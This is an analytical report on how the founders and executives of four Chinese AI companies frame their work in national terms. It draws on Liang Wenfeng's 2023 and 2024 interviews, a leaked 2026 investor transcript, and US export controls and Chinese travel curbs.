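# How the leaders of Chinese AI companies speak of self-reliance and catching up with the United States

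## The four companies, China's self-reliance policy and what counts as nationalist framing

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba are Chinese companies that build large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All four publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. By December 2025 the best Chinese open-weight models barely trailed the top American systems on a popular leaderboard, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

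The leaders of these companies often describe their work in national terms, saying it will end China's dependence on foreign technology or close a gap with the United States. Leaders of American AI labs also talk about China, often as a danger. A common interpretation is that the two kinds of talk mirror each other, and that each side gives the other a reason to hurry. If that is right, the talk matters for safety, because a company in a hurry has less time to test what it releases. Checking this requires separating what leaders say, what their companies do and what their governments want.

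### The companies and who speaks for them

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its ability and efficiency alarmed investors so much that Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips, suffered the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Liang put in around 20 billion yuan of that himself, which kept him in control of the company. One source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that DeepSeek was worth about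 400 billion yuan. There is little public evidence of the valuation, but a stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun on its small indirect stake implied about 351 billion yuan, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) explained (the headline uses Singapore dollars). DeepSeek raised about $15 billion more in October, and Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that analysts expect a stock-market listing soon. Liang speaks for DeepSeek but does so rarely, and most of what outsiders know of his views comes from a few interviews and one leaked investor meeting.

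Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, founded the company and speaks for it on scientific matters, and Zhang Peng is chief executive. Its models are called GLM. City-government funds and private investors hold stakes in the company, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. By mid-June it was worth $95 billion on the market, according to Jiang's figures, more than DeepSeek and Moonshot combined. Zhipu is the only one of the three start-ups under direct American sanctions.

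Yang Zhilin, the founder and chief executive of Moonshot, was once Tang's pupil. *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* (Hindustan Times, 2026) traces many of China's leading AI scientists to a single university lab. Yang finished at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 (Combs, *Who is Zhilin Yang?*, 2026) and started Moonshot in Beijing four years later. Alibaba and Tencent, China's other giant internet group, both own part of the company, whose models are called Kimi. In June 2026, Moonshot was valued at $30 billion. When it released Kimi K3 the next month, American AI and chip stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. The profile *Yang Zhilin* (2026) called K3 the most advanced Chinese open-weight model so far.

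Alibaba is the only one of the four companies that is not a start-up. Jack Ma and a group of partners founded it in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online marketplace. It now runs one of the world's larger cloud-computing businesses, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Its Qwen models come in many sizes, while the three start-ups each concentrate on a single flagship model. In September 2025 Qwen overtook the American company Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, and Joe Tsai, the chairman, speak for the group. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, was its best-known voice among researchers until he left.

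### Self-reliance and the American export controls

Self-reliance (自立自强, literally "standing on one's own and strengthening oneself") is the Chinese policy aim of not depending on foreign technology, above all foreign chips and software. The Communist Party's Central Committee made scientific and technological self-reliance a pillar of national development in October 2020. The focus on AI came later. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a paper by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes the emphasis on AI sovereignty as a fairly recent shift, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. The shift was clear by April 2025, when President Xi Jinping called for nationwide mobilisation to build an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) AI ecosystem in both hardware and software at a study session of the Politburo, the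 Party's top leadership body.

American policy did much to bring this about. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to ship American technology to a listed organisation needs a licence, which Washington usually refuses. A further rule extended the restriction to goods made abroad with American technology, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that had made its chips. A listed company can still sell its products, publish research and release open weights. The department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025.

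In October 2022, the United States broadened its export controls, restricting sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the machines that make them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues call these the "dual shocks" of 2022, and their timing explains a good deal of how Chinese founders have talked since. Within a few weeks, the founders learned that they were behind and that they could no longer buy the best tools for catching up. Commentators in China asked why the breakthrough had not happened there, five years after the government published a national AI plan.

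Washington tightened its limits on chip exports to China in October 2023. Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20, until April 2025, when the Trump administration required licences for it and signalled that it would refuse them. The administration relented that summer, and in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200. Because the hardware that a Chinese lab could legally buy changed several times in three years, a founder's complaint about chips should be dated.

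MERICS's account of the chip market shows most clearly how far China had to go. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, at lower prices. In 2025 DeepSeek considered Huawei's best chip inadequate for training models, and developers complained that Huawei's chips crashed often and that its software was immature. To help close this gap, the state's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in its third. Companies that make models have received much less direct help, mostly vouchers from local governments that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of computing power.

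That difference matters for the label "national champion", which usually means a company that a government favours to succeed on the country's behalf. Kam (2026), in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"*, argues that Beijing increasingly positions AI start-ups this way, but most of Kam's examples make chips or robots, and Kam discusses DeepSeek and Alibaba only briefly. The label suits DeepSeek better now than it did at the start of 2026. People had expected the Big Fund to lead the company's June round, but Liang led it instead. In October, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Still, analysts and headline writers apply the word "champion" to these companies, and founders who have never used it should not be held responsible for it.

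### Why founders' words need careful reading

A founder who says that China must make its own technology is addressing several groups at once, including investors and potential recruits. Investors want to hear that the gap is closing, which puts more pressure on Zhipu, with its public shareholders, than on Liang, who has kept an unusually large share of his company, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026) points out. Kam observes that progress at the frontier depends on a small number of very experienced researchers, whom American firms also want. Chinese labs can offer these researchers a national mission that Californian labs cannot.

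Foreign users give the companies a reason to avoid nationalist language. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of all downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, according to figures cited by Meinhardt and colleagues. A software firm in Jakarta or Chicago has no stake in China's rise and may find talk of it off-putting. An executive can, without lying, sound patriotic to a domestic audience and cosmopolitan to a foreign one.

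Then there are officials, who can reward and punish companies, and have done both to Alibaba. In October 2020 Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power, and Ma largely withdrew from public life.

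He was back in favour by 17 February 2025, when Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing, three weeks after Nvidia's shares fell. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), presents the meeting as encouragement for private business in general. It was the first such meeting since 2018, and technology founders made up a larger share of the guests than they had then, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* reported that Ma and Liang both sat in the front row. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune as *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025), interpreted the meeting as a signal of support after years of turmoil.

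The seating plan is easy to overinterpret. Six entrepreneurs addressed Xi, including the heads of Huawei and Xiaomi, but Global Times' *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* does not list Liang or Ma among the speakers. Liang's presence is good evidence that the leadership valued DeepSeek, but it is no evidence of what he thinks about the nation, because a Chinese businessman would not decline an invitation from Xi.

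Travel controls have tightened since. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not strictly forbidden it. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval for any trip abroad (republished in ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the heads of state firms, but not to private companies, and officials were now choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their rank. Some researchers have had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By late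 September the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that the number of families covered is not publicly known.

These reports rest on anonymous sources. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May, and its article named companies but not the people under restriction. Liang, Tang, Yang and Wu all fit the description, but the reports don't show whether any of them is on the list.

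China's cabinet, the State Council, brought new exit rules into force on 15 September 2026. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the rules give the authorities more grounds to stop a citizen from leaving the country, including certain breaches of export-control and technology rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

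Two other cases have probably caught founders' attention. Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore, sold itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during its investigation. Official favour also offers companies limited protection. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a September 2026 Gizmodo report that China's internet regulator was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, an American model.

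Some statements deserve more weight than others. Praise for self-reliance from someone who may need permission to travel carries no risk for the speaker and reveals little. An admission that Chinese chips fall short, or that a lab would rather train on Nvidia's, deserves more weight because it goes against the official line. Liang gave his published interviews in 2023 and 2024, before the meeting with Xi, the Politburo session on AI and any of the reported travel limits, so he cannot have been echoing those events. He could still have been echoing the self-reliance policy, which was already several years old.

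### Three ideas that run together, and four questions

Self-reliance, catching up and national rivalry can each occur without the others, and in practice they sometimes conflict, though much writing about Chinese AI treats them as one attitude.

A Chinese lab can catch up with American labs without being self-reliant, by using imported technology. Chinese labs closed the gap this way. Many of them built their early models on Meta's Llama, and they trained on Nvidia's chips for as long as they could get them. Insisting on domestic hardware can even slow a lab down, since its engineers must rewrite code that already works on Nvidia's chips. A founder who wants above all to catch up may therefore support self-reliance only reluctantly.

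The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On the leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues consulted in December 2025, the best models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba officially tied for first place with those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They warn that developers can game such rankings and that many benchmark scores come from the companies themselves. The gap was far wider in compute, the processing power available for training and running models. "Six months behind" and "a tenth of the chips" can both accurately describe the same company at the same time, and a speaker will tend to pick the description that suits the audience.

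National mission and rivalry are different purposes. A founder may want China to contribute more to science without wanting the United States to fail. MERICS writes that China's leaders see AI as a historic chance to leapfrog the United States economically and militarily. That rivalry is the government's aim, and attributing it to Tang Jie or Yang Zhilin would require their own words. Journalists also add language of rivalry themselves, as Bloomberg's reporters did when they wrote that the travel curbs were meant to help China "catch up to the US".

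In this report, nationalist framing means presenting a company's work as serving the nation's standing, independence or success against another country. A founder in Paris could also say that their model trails an American competitor by some months, so such a statement counts as nationalist only when the speaker presents the gap as China's and closing it as a service to the country.

The mirror-image claim goes further, holding that Chinese leaders' rhetoric is the counterpart of American lab leaders' warnings about China and that each side's words push the other to go faster. Transcripts can settle whether the two groups talk alike. Showing that one group sped up because of the other's talk requires connecting a specific decision, such as an earlier release or a weakened safety rule, to what the rival said. Four questions, asked of each speaker in turn, help test both parts of the claim.

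Speakers may differ in what they say the nation lacks, which could be chips, money, talent, original research or confidence. Someone who focuses on a shortage at home has a different worry from someone who fears losing a lead, even if both ask for more computing power.

The mirror-image claim depends mostly on whether company leaders call the other country's success a danger. Wanting to catch up with OpenAI is ordinary business ambition, but saying that the world will be less safe or less free if the other side gets there first treats that side as an enemy. If Chinese founders rarely say this, the two sides are less alike than they seem.

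One test of nationalist framing is what executives ask of government. Any industry might ask for subsidies or easier access to chips, but asking the state to restrict the other country's companies is adversarial. It is hard to interpret the absence of public requests, because Chinese executives do most of their lobbying in private.

Do executives give rivalry as a reason for speed, and do they mention safety? This question connects what they say to their company's safety posture, meaning what it commits to, tests, publishes and holds back to limit harm from its models. An executive can cite a foreign competitor to explain why there is no time for more testing. How often an executive mentions safety, at a product launch for example, doesn't reliably show how carefully the company tests, so the answer always needs checking against what the company has published and done.

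## DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng's published interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng gave both of his published interviews about DeepSeek to Waves (暗涌), a Chinese business outlet that covers start-ups and their investors. The first appeared in May 2023, soon after his hedge fund High-Flyer named its new AI company, and the second in July 2024, after DeepSeek had started a price war among Chinese labs. Apart from remarks that leaked from a private investor meeting in May 2026, the interviews are the fullest record of his views. He hardly mentions China's place in the world in the first interview but returns to it repeatedly in the second, which is the source of most of the lines that journalists quote.

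### May 2023: curiosity and 10,000 chips

Yu Lili (于丽丽), the reporter on both interviews, asked why a quantitative fund would build a large language model. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Liang answered that his motive was curiosity. He suspected that human thinking might essentially be a process of putting language together. If so, a language model could develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and he wanted to find out whether he was right. He also planned to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and investigate how it worked.

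Liang said that basic research earns a poor return and that he probably could not find a commercial reason for doing it. The venture capitalists he had approached wanted to cash out sooner than a research lab could allow, so High-Flyer would provide much of the money.

High-Flyer also owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. One Chinese magazine counted no more than five companies in the country with over 10,000 such processors. High-Flyer built up its stock gradually, from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021, the year before the broad American export controls. Liang said he bought them because he was curious about how far AI could go. He compared the purchase to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it. He may also have had American sanctions in mind, since Huawei's troubles began in 2019, but he doesn't say so. He doesn't mention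 the export controls, although they were only seven months old at the time.

In 2024, Liang returned to two of his remarks from 2023 and applied them to China. He said innovation is expensive and wasteful, so it happens only once an economy is sufficiently developed. He also preferred ability to experience when hiring, and by that standard he thought China had plenty of suitable candidates.

### July 2024: originality and imitation

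In May 2024, before Liang's second interview, DeepSeek released V2, an open model that cost users one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut one of its prices five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. V2 was cheap partly because DeepSeek's researchers had redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a model that works out how the words in a text relate to each other. Their version needed only 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the usual design.

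Most Chinese labs at the time copied the structure of Meta's Llama and built products on top of it, so the interviewer asked Liang why DeepSeek had designed its own model structure. His reply broadened into an argument about Chinese industry as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the interview into English, and the wording can be checked against the Chinese text from Waves.

Liang begins by saying that Chinese companies had for years been used to letting others invent things and then making money from the applications. They treated Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, as something that fell from the sky, as if they could lie at home for eighteen months and better hardware would appear. He says they were now treating AI's scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, the same way. But he says generations of people in a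 Western-led technical community had worked tirelessly to produce this progress, and China overlooked that work because it had hardly taken part.

Liang then says that "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the one or two years by which people often say Chinese AI trails American AI. Unless that changes, he says, China will always be a follower. A lab that copies may cut its delay from two years to two months, but it still has to wait for someone else to decide what comes next. By this reasoning, a country could do very well on a leaderboard and still be a follower.

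Liang also talks about catching up in the ordinary way, and accepts measured gaps, in the same interview where he complains that counting the years misses the point. Asked about efficiency, he estimates that the best Chinese labs need twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they learn less from the same data, which makes four times the computing power for the same result. He says DeepSeek's job is to keep narrowing these gaps.

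Liang says China lacks confidence, and knowledge of how to organise a dense group of talented people to produce something new. He rules out a lack of capital, because China's economy is large and companies such as ByteDance and Tencent make big profits by world standards. He recalls that when ChatGPT appeared, everyone in China, from investors to the biggest technology companies, decided that the gap was too wide and that they should stick to applications.

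This part of the argument was easier for Liang to make because his hedge fund was funding the company. He told Waves that he had no short-term plans to raise money, but two years later the company took outside investment. That doesn't refute him, since he was talking about what had held China back in the past, though the company evidently needed more money as well as confidence to stay at the frontier.

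Liang attributes Nvidia's lead to the joint work of the whole Western technical community and industry, rather than to one company's efforts alone. Members of that community can see the next generation of technology coming and have a roadmap for it. He says many Chinese chips fail to develop because their makers have no such community and get their information second-hand. Elsewhere in the interview, he says that Nvidia's products contain no real secrets and are easy to copy in theory, but that a rival has to assemble a team and then chase the next generation, so Nvidia's advantage remains large. If he is right, the state's Big Fund cannot close the chip gap alone.

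From this he concludes that China needs someone at the technical frontier, and that as its economy develops it should contribute and stop free-riding. He had remarked on innovation and wealth in 2023, and now argues that a richer China has an obligation to contribute. Liang thinks attitudes will change once people see innovators succeed. When he was growing up in Guangdong in the 1990s, parents would visit his father, a primary-school teacher, and say that studying was useless because there was so much money to be made. A generation later the easy money had gone and they thought differently. He says society still needs "a pile of facts and a process" before it values difficult research in the same way.

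### Chips, open source and local graduates

Liang mentions the American restrictions only briefly. When asked whether he planned to raise money, he said DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. UTS's *DeepSeek* reports that, in Chinese media, he also called the ban the company's "main challenge". This admission deserves some weight by the standard set out earlier.

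It is unclear how badly the embargo was hurting DeepSeek at that point. According to ChinaTalk, the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that the company had access to more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation after the A100, when it publicly acknowledged only 10,000 A100s. If Patel was roughly right, Liang was describing a limit on future growth more than a present shortage. He complains about the embargo but doesn't say what anyone should do about it. He does not ask Washington to lift it or Beijing to retaliate, and he does not promise to switch to Chinese chips.

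Liang defended open source by arguing that when technology changes quickly, secrecy protects a company only briefly, and that even OpenAI's closed approach can't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, who learn by doing the work. In his view, the company loses little by publishing, and researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He said DeepSeek would not switch to closed source because building a strong technical ecosystem came first.

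Reuters gives a misleading version of one sentence in this passage. Its profile, which Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025), quotes Liang as saying that a company that opens its models "will have soft power". Soft power usually means a country's ability to get its way through attraction instead of force or payment, so the phrase suggests that Liang saw open models as a tool of Chinese influence abroad. In the Chinese text, he says such a company will have 文化的吸引力, "cultural attraction", and does not use 软实力, the standard term for soft power. ChinaTalk translates the phrase literally, while in MR Online's version giving back "attracts talent". That is probably close to what Liang meant, since he had just been explaining what makes researchers proud of their work.

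He also took some pride in local recruits, and said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. The team's members were new graduates of top Chinese universities, fourth- or fifth-year doctoral students working as interns, and people a few years out of college. He said the fifty best people in the field might not be in China, "but perhaps we can train such talents ourselves".

The 2023 interview suggests that DeepSeek's approach to hiring had a more mundane origin than self-reliance. High-Flyer had long preferred beginners, on the theory that an experienced person will tell you at once how to do something, while a novice has to work it out and may find a better way. Of its two main salespeople, one had traded German machinery and the other had written code for a brokerage. DeepSeek inherited this preference. By 2024 Liang had added a national argument, saying that China undervalued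 its best people because so little difficult research was done there that they had few chances to prove themselves.

### How far the interviews are nationalist

The 2023 interview does not meet the definition of nationalist framing, because Liang never presents DeepSeek's work as a service to China. The 2024 interview meets part of it. He wants China to have a higher standing and presents DeepSeek as one of the companies that could help, but he does not present anyone as an opponent.

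Liang directs nearly all his criticism at Chinese business. He says that Chinese companies cared only about money for thirty years and that Chinese investors lost their nerve. He mostly presents the United States as an example to follow. In his view, Silicon Valley is innovative because people there dare to try, and America's most profitable companies are technology firms that spent years laying foundations. When Waves asked why V2 had surprised so many Americans, he said that it was an ordinary innovation by their standards, but they were surprised to see a Chinese company join their game as a contributor. These remarks suggest that he wants American innovators to accept DeepSeek as a peer. He says that OpenAI "is not a god" and won't always lead, but he never suggests that its lead puts China in danger.

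Liang again emphasizes curiosity in the second interview. He says he hires for it and that innovation depends on it as well as on business. His stated goal is AGI, and he doesn't say China must get there first. He expects it in two, five or ten years, and in any case within his lifetime.

Liang's use of the word "we" (我们) gives some support to the other reading. Sometimes he means DeepSeek, as when he explains why "we" cut prices. But DeepSeek was barely a year old when he said that "we" had taken no real part in thirty years of computing innovation, so there the word can only mean China. He switches between the two meanings without comment, as though the company's situation and the country's were the same. English versions can hide this. Where Liang says that "we" cared only about making money, Fortune (2025) replaces the pronoun with "[China's tech industry]", which is a fair guess at his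 meaning but makes him sound more like an outside critic.

Some of the talk about China came from the interviewer, who asked why Chinese companies rush to make money and whether Americans are simply better at invention, but Liang also raised the subject himself. Waves observed that technical leadership alone rarely gives a lab a decisive advantage, and asked what bigger thing DeepSeek was betting on. The question did not mention any country, and Liang could have said AGI, as he does elsewhere, but he answered that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. This is the best evidence that national standing was among his own motives and not just a topic the reporter kept raising.

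Liang similarly says that China's AI needs an ecosystem like the one that supports Nvidia. This goes further than asking to join the Western ecosystem, and a Chinese official could use the line in a speech on self-reliance. But Liang's reason is that Chinese chipmakers learn everything late, and he does not say that dependence on foreigners is humiliating or dangerous.

His words therefore give little support to the mirror-image claim, and he does not give rivalry as a reason for speed in either interview. He does not mention safety either. ChinaTalk noticed that DeepSeek's mission statement left out safety, competition and the stakes for humanity, and mentioned only unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. In July 2024 he promised to keep publishing models on the way to AGI, which he thought might be two years off, but he did not discuss what people might do with them. He expressed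 hardly any rivalry with America, so rivalry cannot explain that omission.

### How Liang became a national figure

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a symposium in Beijing hosted by Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government. The guests came from business, education, science, culture, health and sport. PrivacyTools' *Liang Wenfeng* says the organisers asked him to comment on a draft of the government work report, the premier's annual statement of policy. According to the Reuters profile, he looked strikingly young in the state broadcaster's footage, among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates.

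This came before Nvidia's shares collapsed on 27 January, and four weeks before Liang sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. Officials must therefore have chosen him before most of the world had heard of him, presumably because of DeepSeek's earlier models.

Liang went home for the Lunar New Year to Mililing, a village in Guangdong, where a red banner hailed him as "hometown pride". South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gets hero’s welcome* (2025) reports that visitors from around the country turned the remote village into a tourist attraction. In a later paper on public debate in China, MERICS notes that internet users took pride in a private Chinese company's success.

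In late January Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, described DeepSeek as an achievement that could change the nation's fortunes (国运), which became the best-known phrase of those weeks. A reply to Feng under Liang's name then circulated online. It was most likely fabricated, and without a confirmed author it is not evidence of what Liang thinks. On 4 February, Sun (2025), a media scholar in Sydney, reviewed Liang's public remarks and relied entirely on the Waves interviews.

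Other forgeries spread at the same time, when people wanted to hear from those involved and Liang was saying nothing. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found that AI had generated several supposed photographs of the DeepSeek team, including one in which a woman had a single nostril. Nvidia confirmed to the center that a stirring letter about DeepSeek, supposedly from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to his staff, was also fake.

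After reports that DeepSeek might have taken technology from OpenAI, Hu Xijin, the former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the accusation and posted its answer on the social network Weibo. The Asia Business Daily's *It Feels Like Being Accused of 'Copying Homework'* quotes the answer, which compared the charge to accusing a pupil of copying after the class had stayed up all night solving the problems. The chatbot's answer is not evidence of Liang's own opinions.

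Writers who went back to the interviews tended to find Liang less suited to be a national symbol. Sun calls him a national hero but doubts that anyone who read the interviews would think he wanted to be the poster child for China's nation-building. (Sun dates both interviews to 2023, but the passages Sun quotes come from July 2024.) The Economist's *DeepSeek創始人梁文鋒的故事* (2025) goes further, arguing that DeepSeek challenged Beijing as much as Silicon Valley because it had succeeded outside the state-led model of innovation.

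That February, Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, gave the more familiar account that Liang had founded DeepSeek to break international giants' monopoly on AI with cheap, powerful technology. The closest remark in the interviews is from May 2023. Liang said he hoped that even a small app could afford to use large models, so that the technology would not end up in the hands of "a few people and companies", but he did not say which country they came from.

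## DeepSeek: the leaked investor meeting of May 2026

After July 2024 Liang stopped giving interviews. In May 2026 he spoke for almost four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and he expected the talk to stay private. The host asked everyone not to record the screen or pass on sensitive figures such as the number of chips. Two months later a transcript had spread widely on the Chinese internet. In the talk Liang discussed the gap with the United States in far more detail than in his interviews, and he now blamed it on a lack of compute, where in 2024 he had blamed imitation and a lack of confidence.

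### The transcript and the paused funding round

A PDF of the transcript began to circulate around 22 July 2026. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, obtained a copy. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the newspaper that the meeting took place in May and that the text was genuine. DeepSeek did not reply to the newspaper's enquiries. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted 3 hours 44 minutes. Liang talked for about two and a half hours and then took questions. The full transcript runs to 34,000 Chinese characters.

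Other outlets were more cautious, which was reasonable given the forgeries of early 2025. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the text. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of the question session into English and warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording. The case for authenticity therefore rests mainly on one unnamed investor. Fan and Li also reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. This reaction is some indirect evidence that the leak was real, because DeepSeek could simply have denied a forgery.

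DeepSeek took no official position on the suspension either. *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?* (한, 2026) reported that an insider called the information unreliable. In any case the pause was short, and talks had reopened by 5 August with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reported that the company closed the round in October at nearly double its first target. By then any investor could have read how far behind Liang thought his company was, but this doesn't seem to have deterred many of them.

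The transcript looks like the raw output of speech-recognition software, with sentences that break off and similar-sounding words in place of the right ones. "Office" and "MIS", which Liang and an investor discuss as targets for DeepSeek to match, are almost certainly Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. The Low Down took "MIS" to be a piece of DeepSeek's own training software. The versions in circulation also differ. In the newspaper's copy, Liang says that Zhipu's reasons for releasing open weights are not quite the same as DeepSeek's. In another, asterisks hide the company's name and Liang adds that its openness feels forced. Any single word or number could easily be wrong, but the record of Liang's main arguments is more reliable because he repeats them several times.

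### Compute as the explanation for every gap

Liang told the investors that compute explained every visible difference between Chinese and American AI, whether in talent, models or applications. He said the researchers in both countries were much the same, since many of those in American labs are Chinese, and who leaves and who stays is fairly random. But researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less, he said, so the shortage of chips also creates a gap in skill. He said Chinese labs are short of compute both because they can't buy enough chips and because they have less capital to spend on them. Two years earlier he had ruled out capital as an explanation.

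Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. This is hard to reconcile with Dylan Patel's earlier guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips, which belong to the same series. If Liang's number is right and covers everything DeepSeek could use, the embargo was probably hurting the company more in 2024 than outsiders thought. But Liang was raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to count them conservatively.

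Liang illustrated the shortage by comparing the sizes of models. Many large language models use only some of their parameters for each word they process, and the number of these active parameters largely determines how much computing a model needs. He put the largest model in the world at about 800 billion active parameters, and the largest Chinese ones in the tens of billions. American labs keep such figures secret, so the 800 billion is his estimate. He said training a model of that size would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting the chips needed for the research beforehand. DeepSeek could not train such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from the funding round.

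Liang would have left that out if he had only wanted to impress investors. He planned instead to get as much as possible out of models with around 50 billion active parameters. He expected these models to come close to the best American model then on sale, but not to the larger one that its maker had yet to release. With luck, DeepSeek could start training a model of about 150 billion at the end of 2026.

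Liang's own answers don't always fit his claim that compute explains everything. When an investor asked about post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a mass of raw text, he said DeepSeek was behind mainly in high-quality labelled data. Half of its core researchers were labelling data. Chinese labs had started this work in earnest only about six months before, and he said the bottleneck was time, because neither money nor chips could speed the work up much. He also complained that China spreads its resources across too many labs while the United States concentrates them in three, which is an organisational problem that more chips would not solve.

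### A twentieth of the compute, two years behind

Liang was much vaguer about time than about chips. Within a single answer he put the lag at 12 months, at 12 to 18 months and at 6 to 12 months, and then said that, put simply, "we" were two years behind with a twentieth of America's compute. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gave the lag as six to 18 months. As in 2024, "we" could mean DeepSeek or China, so it isn't clear whose compute Liang was comparing with whose.

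He wanted to be able to tell a better story, in which "we" have a larger fraction of America's compute and trail by six months, or even three. He thought China could overtake the United States in a few chosen areas, but that doing so across the board was unrealistic while the compute gap remained so large.

Some arithmetic shows how a ratio of chips relates to a delay in years. Suppose the leader's compute grows g-fold every year, and a follower with a twentieth as much grows at the same rate. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where g^t = 20, which gives

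t = ln 20 / ln g.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the delay is ln 20 / ln 4, or about 2.2 years. It falls to 1.9 years at fivefold growth and rises to 2.7 at threefold. "A twentieth of the compute" and "two years behind" are therefore nearly equivalent, provided that compute alone decides how good a model is.

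The lower estimates are more flattering. If compute grows fourfold a year, a lab that trails by one year performs as if it had a quarter of the leader's compute. If it really has a twentieth, it is getting five times as much out of each chip as the formula assumes. Liang would credit efficient design, and DeepSeek has a good record there. Followers also have an easier task, because they can see which methods worked for the leader, skip the failed experiments, and even train on the leader's outputs. The target of six months corresponds to half the leader's compute, and three months to about 70 per cent. Liang expected to have much less than that, so his plan depends on efficiency continuing to make up the difference.

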